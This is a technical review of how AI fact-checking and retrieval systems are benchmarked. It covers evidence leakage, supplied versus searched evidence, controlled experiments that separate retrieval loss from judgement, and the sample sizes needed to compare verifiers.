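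The wording of a claim doesn't always show how it can be refuted. The claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate looks as if official statistics would settle it, but there were no comparable statistics. Fact-checkers refuted it because it relied on a decade-old document from the US aid agency.

This makes the search partly circular. To look for squalene, a researcher must already suspect that the claim is false and ask why anyone would believe it, but that suspicion needs evidence too. Glockner and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by using the claim's context, such as who made it and what they linked to. Their sample is small and comes from two American sites, so the 27% is a rough figure. A current search agent that can trace a claim to its original post may also do better than the systems they considered.

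A benchmark could include both the claimant's source and the facts about squalene in the verifier's input. It could then fairly test the verifier's judgement, but most of the investigation would already have been done.

### Evidence that contains the verdict

The easiest way to get sufficient evidence for a real-world claim is to use a fact-checker's article about it, which states the verdict. Evidence is "leaked" if it contains information that existed only after someone had verified the claim. Glockner and colleagues looked for leaks in MultiFC, whose evidence comes from web searches, by checking for the addresses of fact-checking sites and for phrases that suggest a leak. They found leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 misinformation claims. About 84% of the flagged snippets they read were real leaks, but 32 of 100 claims with nothing flagged also had leaked evidence.

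They then trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from the search snippets alone. It was right for 59% of the claims with leaked evidence and 23% of the others. Adding the claims didn't change the first figure and raised the second only to 26%. A verifier can therefore do fairly well on leaked evidence without comparing it with the claim, just as a claim-only model can do well on FEVER.

A leak can also lower a score. According to *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), the system sometimes found a published fact-check and gave the correct verdict, but the annotators had chosen a different label, often "not enough evidence".

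One precaution is to filter the search. For QuanTemp++, a dataset of numerical claims, *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) removed results from more than 150 fact-checking sites and asked the search engine only for pages published before each claim.

*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* estimates how much later evidence helps. On AVeriTeC, Qwen3-14B judged 78.2% of claims correctly with evidence that the researchers could date to before the claim, and 84.4% when they removed the date limit. Most of this gap probably comes from missing evidence rather than hindsight. For 54% of the claims, the researchers found no evidence with a suitable date, so the model had nothing to read until they removed the limit, which raised accuracy by 9.0 points. For the other claims, removing the limit raised accuracy by 3.1 points, and even that may overstate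 the effect of hindsight because the limit also excluded undated pages. On QuanTemp++, where only 4.1% of the evidence was newer than the claim, accuracy barely changed.

Another precaution is to keep the fact-check but delete its conclusions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) did this for 190 claims in each of four languages. GPT-4o-mini removed every sentence that stated or strongly implied a verdict, and two small models judged the claims from the remaining text.

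| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |

Machine translation into English raised Llama's accuracy to 64% for Greek and 51% for Romanian, so language was a large obstacle even when retrieval was not one. However, Shah describes the scores as covering only refuted claims, but they correspond to whole numbers out of all 190 claims in each language, and 81 of the German claims have another label. The scores may therefore mainly show how often each model answered "refuted".

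Shah did not test the articles with the verdict sentences left in, so the experiment can't show how much those sentences help. With them deleted, the articles still contain the facts the journalist chose, in an order designed to lead to the verdict. For example, an article about the Velmar Bridge that gives the length of each closure and then explains why an afternoon closure for a film crew doesn't count is still an argument for the verdict without its last line.

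Shah also altered key details in the sentences closest to each claim, and Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80% to as low as 17%. The answer key stayed the same, although "refuted" may no longer have been the right verdict for the altered text. Some of the answers marked wrong were therefore probably correct for the evidence Llama was given.

### Medical answers without prepared evidence

*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies claims for which nobody had prepared evidence. Its main dataset, MedExpert, contains 540 medical questions with answers written by language models, in which clinicians marked factual errors. The researchers split each answer into claims, retrieved ten passages per claim and used a verifier to judge each one.

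For comparison, they used four datasets of ready-made claims with annotated evidence: SciFact, SciFact-Open, HealthVer and CovidFact. They replaced each dataset's own small collection with the same 30.3 million medical passages used for MedExpert. The table gives results for GPT-5.4 with the best retriever, counting only a "refuted" verdict as catching an error.

| Dataset | Annotated evidence in the collection | False items caught | F1 |
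|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 90% | 81% | 0.67 |
| SciFact-Open | 81% | 79% | 0.73 |
| HealthVer | 42% | 38% | 0.39 |
| CovidFact | 14% | 34% | 0.50 |
| MedExpert, rechecked sentences | No annotated evidence | 26% | 0.35 |
| MedExpert, all sentences | No annotated evidence | 17% | 0.08 |

Huang and colleagues explain the pattern by three conditions that closed-ended benchmarks tend to meet and open-ended checking doesn't. The evidence must be comprehensive, meaning that the collection contains what is needed to settle the claim. It must be identifiable, so that a retriever can pick it out from millions of other passages. It must also be aligned with the claim, so that the two can be compared directly. If a claim says that adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, but the passage gives a dose of 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight, a verifier has to assume a weight and convert the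 dose before it can compare them.

The F1 scores exaggerate the contrast. Only 224 of MedExpert's roughly 10,000 sentences carry an error label, so even a low rate of false alarms sharply lowers F1. Many of the labels were also doubtful. When five clinicians rechecked 225 sentences marked as wrong, they kept the factual-error label for only 86. The 26% in the table is the share of those 86 that the system caught, and it is a fairer measure than F1. The comparison between datasets also isn't controlled, because the claims differ as well as the evidence. A subtle error in advice to a pregnant patient may be harder to judge than a reversed scientific finding, whatever evidence the packet contains.

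In a separate analysis of the verifiers' reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each step of their written explanations, from choosing passages to stating a verdict. It found no fault in 89% of GPT-5.4's explanations, although the full system missed about three-quarters of the clinicians' errors. Mistral Small 3 caught the most errors of the six verifiers (35%) but had the fewest faultless explanations (64%). Claude's labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, so the percentages of faultless explanations are approximate. Still, GPT-5.4 seems to have read most of its packets competently, and a test of reading alone would have given little indication of how many errors the full system would miss.

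Much of the trouble came from the retrieved passages. Only 14.5% of those from the best retriever met all five conditions: they were on the right subject, matched the claim's scope, came from a reliable source, clearly supported or contradicted the claim, and were cut at sensible points. Live web search didn't help. The system caught 17% of the errors with Google's general results and 26% with the fixed collection.

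### Judging sources and weighing conflicts

A curator's choice of sources can change a model's verdict. One claim from MedExpert equates dizziness upon standing with "orthostatic hypotension", which a clinician had marked as an error because the term is a specific diagnosis. GPT-5.4 refuted the claim when given passages from the medical collection, which define the condition as a measured drop in blood pressure. It supported the claim when given Google results, partly because a page from UCLA Health puts the diagnosis in brackets after "feeling dizzy when standing up".

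Each verdict is reasonable given its evidence packet. To reach the second, the verifier had to judge that a hospital's advice page uses medical terms more loosely than a reference work does. Anyone who supplied only the reference passages would have made that judgement for the verifier.

Defenders can reply that source reliability is a separate question, as Rashkin and colleagues do in their definition of attribution. Defenders can also include weak sources in the packet and tell the verifier where each passage comes from. That would test whether a model discounts a bad source it is given, but not whether it would look for a better one.

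Conflicting sources are easier to keep in a controlled test. Of HealthVer's 1,851 claims, 477 have both supporting and refuting evidence. In the medical study, the share of explanations that failed to reconcile conflicting passages ranged from 2.5% for GPT-5.4 to 10.3% for Gemma 3. All six verifiers received the same passages, so a test that supplies the evidence can reveal differences in this skill. But the curator still controls how the dispute looks. From the same literature, a curator could set one large trial against another or against nine opinion pieces, and the verifier would face a different problem in each case.

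### Recognising that the evidence is incomplete

Real search results are often inconclusive. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, collected 5,490 pairs of claims and passages for a dataset called DRUID. The claims come from seven fact-checking sources and most of the passages from Google and Bing. People judged that about half of the automatically retrieved passages took no clear position on the claim or were insufficient to settle it. The researchers compared DRUID with CounterFact and ConflictQA, two datasets often used to study how models treat evidence, whose artificial passages always contain enough to settle the claim.

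Artificial passages also contradicted the models' memory more often. Llama 3.1 8B's answer without evidence conflicted with 97% of CounterFact's supporting passages, compared with 58% of DRUID's. Refuting passages in the artificial datasets often made a model less likely to answer "false", but this rarely happened with DRUID. Experiments that test a model's memory against invented evidence may therefore overstate how often models resist evidence. The study covered only two small, older models, so the size of the difference may not be the same in current ones.

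The same experiments found that models made more use of refuting passages from fact-checking sites. Hagström and colleagues suggest that these articles are more direct and more likely to address the claim itself. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a later overview that includes their work, also reports that models made more use of evidence published after the claim. Such leaked evidence may make a model look better at using evidence in general than it is.

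A controlled test can include incomplete packets, as INTEGROUND did, and measure whether a verifier detects the gap, but it can't measure whether a verifier that is allowed to search again stops when the evidence isn't there. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. Of these, 300 concern features newer than the searchable documents, so the right response is to say that the answer is missing.

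Compared with no search, a single search made correct admissions more common in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. When the models could then judge whether their passages were sufficient and request up to two more searches, correct admissions became less common in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on the answerable questions hardly changed (68.5% to 69.3%). The test used questions rather than claims to verify, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model's caution with one fixed packet will carry over to a system that keeps searching.

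### Evidence too large for a prompt

Sometimes there is too much evidence for anyone to supply as text that a model can read. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 53,368 claims with one of 80 databases. The average claim comes with 11 tables and 4.6 million records, or about 110 million tokens as text. So a verifier has to write database queries, which can sort or average millions of records and return a short result.

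This is context-grounded verification by the usual definition, since the database is the only permitted evidence and every model gets the same one. But each model reads only the results of its own queries, so the evidence it sees still varies from model to model, which a shared packet was meant to prevent.

The researchers tested 30 models, allowing up to 20 database queries per claim. GPT-5-mini did best, at 82.7%, and 17 models scored below 55%. Without the database, GPT-5-mini scored 36.7%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so its memory helped little. The researchers did not test the largest models of the time, and today's best would probably score higher.

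Nearly all of the leading models' queries ran without an error (93% for GPT-5-mini and 99% for Claude Haiku 4.5). Theologitis and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how models compose queries to explore the data. That can't explain every failure, because the rates for each label imply that over two-fifths of GPT-5-mini's errors were on claims labelled NEI. Some of those claims are opinions or hypothetical statements, which no query could settle.

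One could restore an ordinary test by running the right query in advance and giving the verifier the result. One claim about a database of California schools is that the five cities with the lowest enrolment are Coulterville, Pinecrest, Shaver Lake, Emigrant Gap and Hyampom. The right query returns a list of those five cities. Given that list, the verifier only has to match names, because whoever wrote the query has already done the reasoning.

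Other systems must also decide which data to consult. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) describes a group of cooperating language models that must discover which databases are available before querying them. The paper notes that most earlier systems work on single tables of a few hundred rows, which fit in a prompt.

### When search and inference guide each other

Someone who defends supplying the evidence can accept everything above, because the test is meant only to measure how well a system judges a claim from the evidence it is given. The system's builders can test its search separately. Some real tasks also require only that judgement, such as checking a summary against its source document. The checker already has the evidence, and searching the web wouldn't show whether the summary matches the document.

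This is a good reply when the search doesn't depend on the verifier. If a retriever runs a single query built from the claim's wording, the verifier has no influence over the evidence packet. A team can then improve either component and roughly predict the gain, although the verifier's accuracy with incomplete packets still varies with the retriever.

The reply fails when the verifier's conclusion from one passage determines what it looks for next. Suppose a system has found that the Velmar Bridge was closed for 49 days in spring 2023 and 61 days in 2024. The gap is 12 days, so a second closure of two weeks in autumn 2023 would make the claim false, and the system should look for one. If the 2024 closure had lasted 200 days, a two-week closure wouldn't matter and the search could reasonably stop. The system has to do the subtraction before it can choose the right search. With a prepared packet,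 the subtraction looks like the last step, but in an actual investigation it also guides the search.

In a medical example from Huang and colleagues, a verifier checking whether elderly patients need a lower dose of a drug may have to combine one passage linking age to declining liver function with another linking liver function to dosage. The claim doesn't mention the liver, so the second search depends on understanding the first passage. The shark claim is harder because writing a useful query requires a guess about someone else's reasoning.

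In such cases the probability of a complete packet, r in the earlier formula, depends partly on the verifier's own inferences. A model that reasons well may gain most of its advantage by generating better questions, which it has no chance to do when the evidence is supplied. Two models could tie on prepared packets and differ greatly when they search for evidence, or the reverse. In HERB's results the two rankings diverged widely, with GPT-4o first when it searched and last when it received the evidence.

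How much is lost by separating search from judgement depends on the claim. Most FEVER claims need only one sentence of evidence, and the agent built by Pavlíček and colleagues showed no clear gain on FEVER from choosing its own searches. The separation probably loses little for claims like these. It loses much more for the two-thirds of misinformation claims in Glockner and colleagues' sample that fact-checkers refuted by working out where the claim came from.

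## Experiments that separate finding from judging

Researchers can control the evidence while keeping search in the experiment. They run the same questions under several conditions, changing one thing at a time, and compare the scores. Most of the experiments below use question answering, but the same designs work for claim verification.

### Adding help one step at a time

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) presents a benchmark of research-level science problems. PhD students based each problem on a recent theoretical paper and listed the concepts needed to solve it, such as theorems and formulas. They then collected documents containing those concepts, along with distractors on the same topic. Fourteen models attempted each problem twice with each of four different inputs.

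| Input | What the model receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | The problem | 55.9% |
| Concepts only | The problem and the list of concepts | 75.4% |
| Related only | The problem and the documents that contain the concepts | 62.9% |
| Full set | The problem, those documents and the distractors | 51.2% |

Listing the concepts raised scores by 19.5 points, which is an estimate of how much the models lost by not knowing them. Replacing the list with documents lowered scores by 12.5 points. The researchers call this drop "retrieval loss", although this step involves no search. It measures how well a model extracts a concept from a paper and works out how to apply it. Adding distractors lowered scores by another 11.7 points.

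Comparing scores across document settings can explain differences between models that a single score would hide. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were within 2 points of each other with no documents and about 3 points apart with the related documents. With the full set of documents, GPT-5.2 scored 71.1% and Gemini 53.7%, apparently because Gemini handled the distractors worse.

Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the full set than with no documents. The researchers suggest that documents lead models to abandon a workable approach without finding a better one. The models may also have missed much of what the documents contained. Another model analyzed the written reasoning of five models and judged that they used about 28% of the required concepts, with or without documents, and 69% when they had the list. One possible reason is that the test shortened long texts to 30,000 characters by deleting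 the middle, which may have removed some of the concepts.

The instruction-only score is also surprisingly high. The annotators kept a problem only if a model such as DeepSeek-R1 failed it three times without the concepts, yet the 14 models solved more than half of the problems without them. Screening with one model evidently doesn't rule out that another can answer from memory or by reasoning independently, so each model needs to be tested separately without evidence.

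In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for questions about long PDFs, which averaged 51 pages and included tables and charts. They gave four models the pages containing the evidence, then added the coordinates of the relevant regions, and finally written statements of the facts in those regions. The pages alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 4.1 points and Qwen3-VL-235B's by 11.6. The coordinates helped little. The written facts gave every model its largest gain, which suggests that the models' main difficulty was reading facts off the page.

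Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.5% in the ordinary test and 92.0% when given all the facts. The much smaller Ministral3-8B scored 36.2% in the ordinary test and 78.6% with the facts. Supplying the facts reduced the gap between them from 34 points to 13, and the 13-point gap is a better estimate of how much they differ in reasoning.

These gaps don't measure each skill separately, because help with one step can change how a model handles the next. When Feng and colleagues supplied only the right pages, the stronger models sometimes became worse at marking the relevant region. These models had previously drawn large boxes that happened to include the region, but now drew small boxes around the wrong row of a table. Adding the region's coordinates to the prompt had little effect, but this doesn't prove that locating the region was easy, because models may find coordinates hard to use.

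### Dividing up the loss

Scores with and without evidence can be combined into one figure. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, calculates how much of the benefit of gold evidence a model keeps in a harder condition:

share recovered = (score in that condition − score with no evidence) / (score with gold evidence − score with no evidence)

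All three scores must come from the same model on the same questions. A model that scores 0.60 with retrieved evidence has gained 0.50 if it scores 0.10 without evidence, but only 0.10 if it scores 0.50 without evidence. If we treat the concept list as the gold evidence in the science benchmark, the average model recovered 7.0 of a possible 19.5 points, or 36%, from the related documents.

The ratio is unreliable when gold evidence adds little. For Claude Opus 4.8's AVeriTeC results, described earlier, it is (24 − 51) / (55 − 51), or −675%, which is hard to interpret. Xia discards the ratio when gold evidence gives no benefit and reports the underlying scores alongside it. The ratio can also exceed 100%, because gold passages sometimes leave out useful surrounding text.

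Another approach separates questions by whether the search succeeded. *VELD-QA* (2026) does this for questions about visual evidence in long documents. When the search returned every gold page, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the gold pages alone. When it missed a gold page, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points even when every gold page was there, so much of its loss would remain with a better retriever. Questions with successful searches may also be easier in other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than one in which researchers change the evidence themselves.

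Distractors can lower accuracy both while a model reasons and when it answers. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* reports that Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of multi-step questions correctly with distractors present throughout. Removing them after the model had written its reasoning, but before it answered, raised the score to 39.5%. Removing them from the start raised it to 47.0%. More than half of the loss arose during reasoning, so a filter applied just before the answer would come too late to prevent that part.

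### Searching a fixed collection

When an experiment supplies the documents, it doesn't test how a model chooses what to search for. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lets the model choose its searches but fixes the collection it searches. The questions come from BrowseComp, a set of hard questions for systems that browse the web. A model proposed pages that supported each answer, and 14 annotators spent over 400 hours checking them and filling gaps. The final set has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, many of them distractors that web searches had returned for parts of the questions.

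The researchers then paired language models with different retrievers. Each model wrote its own queries and decided when to stop searching. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the share of the annotated evidence that the model's searches found.

| Model | Keyword search (BM25) | Embedding search (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% (61.7%) | 70.1% (79.0%) |
| o3 | 49.3% (56.6%) | 63.5% (73.2%) |
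| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% (22.8%) | 28.7% (35.3%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% (16.4%) | 35.4% (36.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% (21.3%) | 36.8% (47.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% (3.1%) | 10.4% (7.8%) |

With the same keyword search and documents, GPT-5 found almost four times as much of the evidence as GPT-4.1 and searched more than twice as often. Both models are old, but the comparison still shows that how much evidence a system finds depends on the model as well as the retriever.

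GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% when it received all the evidence and 14.6% when it used keyword search. Annotators reviewed every question it got wrong with all the evidence and confirmed that the evidence was enough to answer it. Few of the experiments in earlier sections included such a check. Qwen3-32B used evidence fairly well but did little searching. It scored 83.3% with all the evidence but only 10.4% with its best retriever, and it made about one search per question.

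A model can also find more evidence without judging claims more accurately. With embedding search, Claude Sonnet 4 found about 10 percentage points more of the evidence than GPT-4.1, but their accuracy was nearly equal. GPT-4.1 may have made better use of the evidence it found, or it may have been able to judge more of the claims without evidence. Testing both models without evidence would help separate these explanations.

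### Whether 100,000 documents are enough

A fixed collection makes comparisons between agents fairer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses BrowseComp-Plus partly for this reason. However, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, object that its 100,000 documents make search too easy. Developers can tune a system to such a small collection, and a real search has to rank the right page above millions of plausible alternatives. Their own benchmark, BrowseComp-Wikipedia, pairs 232 of the original BrowseComp questions with an index of 25.6 million Wikipedia documents.

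Anticipating this objection, Chen and colleagues added web pages until the collection held 9.8 million documents, about 98 times the original number, and tested two models again. They correctly concluded that the larger collection did not change how the retrievers ranked, but it did shrink the lead of embedding search over keyword search. The lead fell from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B, and from 6.5 points to 3.6 for Search-R1, a model trained to search. Both models usually made only one or two searches per question, so the test is weak evidence about agents that make twenty.

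Other results support the concern about size. In *MExAS* (2026), which tests whether agents can find every relevant document, agents based on OpenAI's Codex missed more relevant documents on all ten tasks as the collection grew from about 100 documents to its full size. Researchers can measure this effect by keeping the questions the same and adding documents. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) runs 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions against both the original collection and one with 900,000 extra documents. One of the benchmarks in *CORE* (2026) moves the questions to a web collection of 400 billion tokens built by others for another purpose.

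A bigger collection has drawbacks too. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points with 232 questions, compared with 3 points with 830. A model can also remember the answers to published questions, whatever the collection's size. Yang and colleagues avoid that problem by scoring whether a system retrieves the right page, but that score doesn't measure judgement. Collections with the same name can also differ in their contents. *CORE* ran the BrowseComp-Wikipedia questions on 6.1 million articles, less than a quarter as many documents as in the original index.

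### Checking that the evidence made the difference

When gold evidence raises a score, the fact it contains may not be the only cause. The new passage may also be longer, come from a more relevant page, or replace something misleading. *TESSERA* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations with a matched control.

For 715 questions, one stored passage from Wikipedia contained all the evidence, but the three passages that reached the model did not. Replacing the third passage with the one that held the evidence raised accuracy from 49.1% to 78.5%. Of these questions, 667 also allowed a test with a different passage from the same page, within 20% of the same length.

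| Third passage | Correct answers of 667 |
|---|---|
| Original search result | 339 |
| Another passage from the evidence page | 353 |
| The passage with the evidence | 522 |

The evidence passage added 183 correct answers and the control added 14, so being from the right page and having the right length explain very little of the gain. The control's effect varied by dataset. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the control added 23 correct answers, compared with 99 for the evidence passage. Some of those pages probably mention the answer more than once. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the control lowered the number correct by 8.

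In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested search agents with matched evidence. They chose BrowseComp-Plus questions that a model had first answered wrongly from memory, and intervened at different points in its search. Putting a page with the answer at the top of the first results raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 22 points, but the agent opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Putting the decisive passage in its prompt raised accuracy by 51 points compared with putting in an unhelpful one.

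The same intervention exposed a different fault in Nemotron, another small model. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit, and never gave an answer. A test that supplied the passage without a search tool could not have revealed this. These tests used only 25 or 26 questions per model, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

Pagadala and colleagues also show why a retriever's own score is a poor substitute for these tests. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer-bearing documents found by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 6.0.

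### A plan for comparing two verifiers

Suppose a team wants to compare verifiers A and B on 400 claims. It could run each verifier twice under each of six conditions. The scores below are invented averages of the two runs.

| Condition | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 50% | 62% |
| Gold evidence | 86% | 82% |
| Gold evidence with distractors | 80% | 80% |
| Frozen keyword results | 62% | 68% |
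| Frozen embedding results | 74% | 72% |
| Open search | 78% | 71% |

The frozen results come from one search per claim. For the distractor condition, the team replaces the lowest-ranked irrelevant passages in the frozen embedding results with any missing gold passages of similar length. The original and edited packets differ only in the evidence that the search missed. A same-page control, as in the experiment by Hua and colleagues, would check that the gold passages themselves make the difference.

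In open search, each verifier writes its own queries but searches the same collection with the same embedding retriever. If the verifiers searched the live web instead, a change in score could come from the pages available as well as from the queries.

Assume that 45% of the claims have the most common label. The subtractions are then as follows, in percentage points.

| Subtraction | What it estimates | A | B |
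|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only − always giving the most common label | Memory and clues in the wording | 5 | 17 |
| Gold − claim only | Evidence gain | 36 | 20 |
| Gold − gold with distractors | Distraction | 6 | 2 |
| Gold with distractors − frozen embedding results | Retrieval loss | 6 | 8 |
| Open search − frozen embedding results | Benefit of choosing its own searches | 4 | −1 |

Model B judges more claims correctly without evidence and is less easily distracted. Model A improves more when given evidence and is better at searching for it. However, B had less room to improve, so A's larger gain does not necessarily mean it uses evidence better.

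The instructions need as much attention as the packets. A verifier told to answer "not enough information" (NEI) whenever evidence is missing should give that answer to every claim in the claim-only condition, so its score there won't measure memory. The prompt for that condition has to ask whether the claim is true. In the other conditions, the team can ask for separate verdicts on whether the claim is true and whether the evidence supports it. Claims labelled NEI need passages that people have confirmed are related but insufficient, and the team should report results for these claims separately.

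Comparing the two runs of each condition measures the rerun noise. If a share d of the verdicts changes between right and wrong, rerun noise adds a standard error of √(d / 2n) to a score from one run on n claims. In the repeated test by Pavlíček and colleagues, 11 of 293 verdicts changed in this way, so the standard error is 0.8 percentage points. Open search will usually vary more, because a second run can also find different passages. Its extra variation over the frozen conditions is a rough estimate of how much the search contributes.

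If the team saves the passages that verifiers A and B find in open search, it can also test each verifier on the packets the other found. If both do better with A's packets, A is the better searcher, regardless of which one judges better.

### Testing whether verifier and retriever interact

In the invented results, B leads by 6 points with keyword search and A leads by 2 with embedding search. Neither retriever gives a ranking that holds for both. To test whether this could be chance, the team compares how much each verifier gains from the better retriever:

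interaction = (A with embedding − A with keyword) − (B with embedding − B with keyword) = (74 − 62) − (72 − 68) = 8 points

The analysis calculates the same quantity for each claim and uses the variation between claims to get a confidence interval. If the standard deviation is 0.7, the standard error with 400 claims is 0.7 / √400, or 3.5 points. For an estimate of 8 points, the 95% interval then runs from about 1 to 15 points, which would be modest evidence of an interaction.

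In a clearer case from BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 gained 20.8 points from embedding search and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.6, which moved GPT-4.1 from behind Gemini to ahead of it. The 11.2-point difference between these gains has a standard error of about 2.9, even if all four scores are treated as independent. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the pair was chosen after looking through the whole table. Still, a team that tested only one retriever could not have noticed the reversal.

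### How many claims the comparison needs

Many of these differences are too small for a small test to detect. For an accuracy of 80% on 63 claims, the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 63) = 0.099

or about 10 points either way. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from about 68% to 88%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes 246 claims, and reducing it to 3 points takes 683.

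It helps to compare the verifiers claim by claim, as Wang recommends. Suppose A alone is right on 9 of the 63 claims and B alone is right on 3. A leads by 9.5 percentage points, but if the verifiers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's exact test, which Hua and colleagues also use.

With gold evidence, Claude Opus 4.8 had a net gain of four correct verdicts on 63 AVeriTeC claims. Even if the evidence corrected four verdicts and spoiled none, the same test shows that chance would produce a split that one-sided 12.5% of the time, so the study can't establish that gold evidence helped Claude on those claims. The net loss of 27 verdicts with retrieved evidence is far too large to be chance.

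Repeating the runs doesn't solve this problem. Given the rerun noise that Pavlíček and colleagues observed, a second run on the same 63 claims would reduce the margin only from 9.9 to about 9.6 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from which claims are in the test, so a team with a limited budget should usually add claims before adding runs beyond the second.

### Which setting suits which question

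Few teams need all six conditions. The choice depends on what they want to decide.

| Question | Suitable setting |
|---|---|
| Does a summary agree with its source? | The whole source document, with no search |
| Which verifier judges evidence better? | Complete and deliberately incomplete packets, with a claim-only run |
| Which verifier works best with an existing retriever? | Frozen results from that retriever |
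| Which retriever should a system use? | A fixed collection, with at least two verifiers |
| Which agent is better at investigating? | Open search in a large fixed collection, with saved queries and packets |
| How often will a finished system be right about new claims? | The live web, with recent claims and saved copies of the pages |

A team choosing a verifier for a single-query system can test candidates on frozen search results alone. If the verifier will write its own queries, the team also needs to test it with open search.
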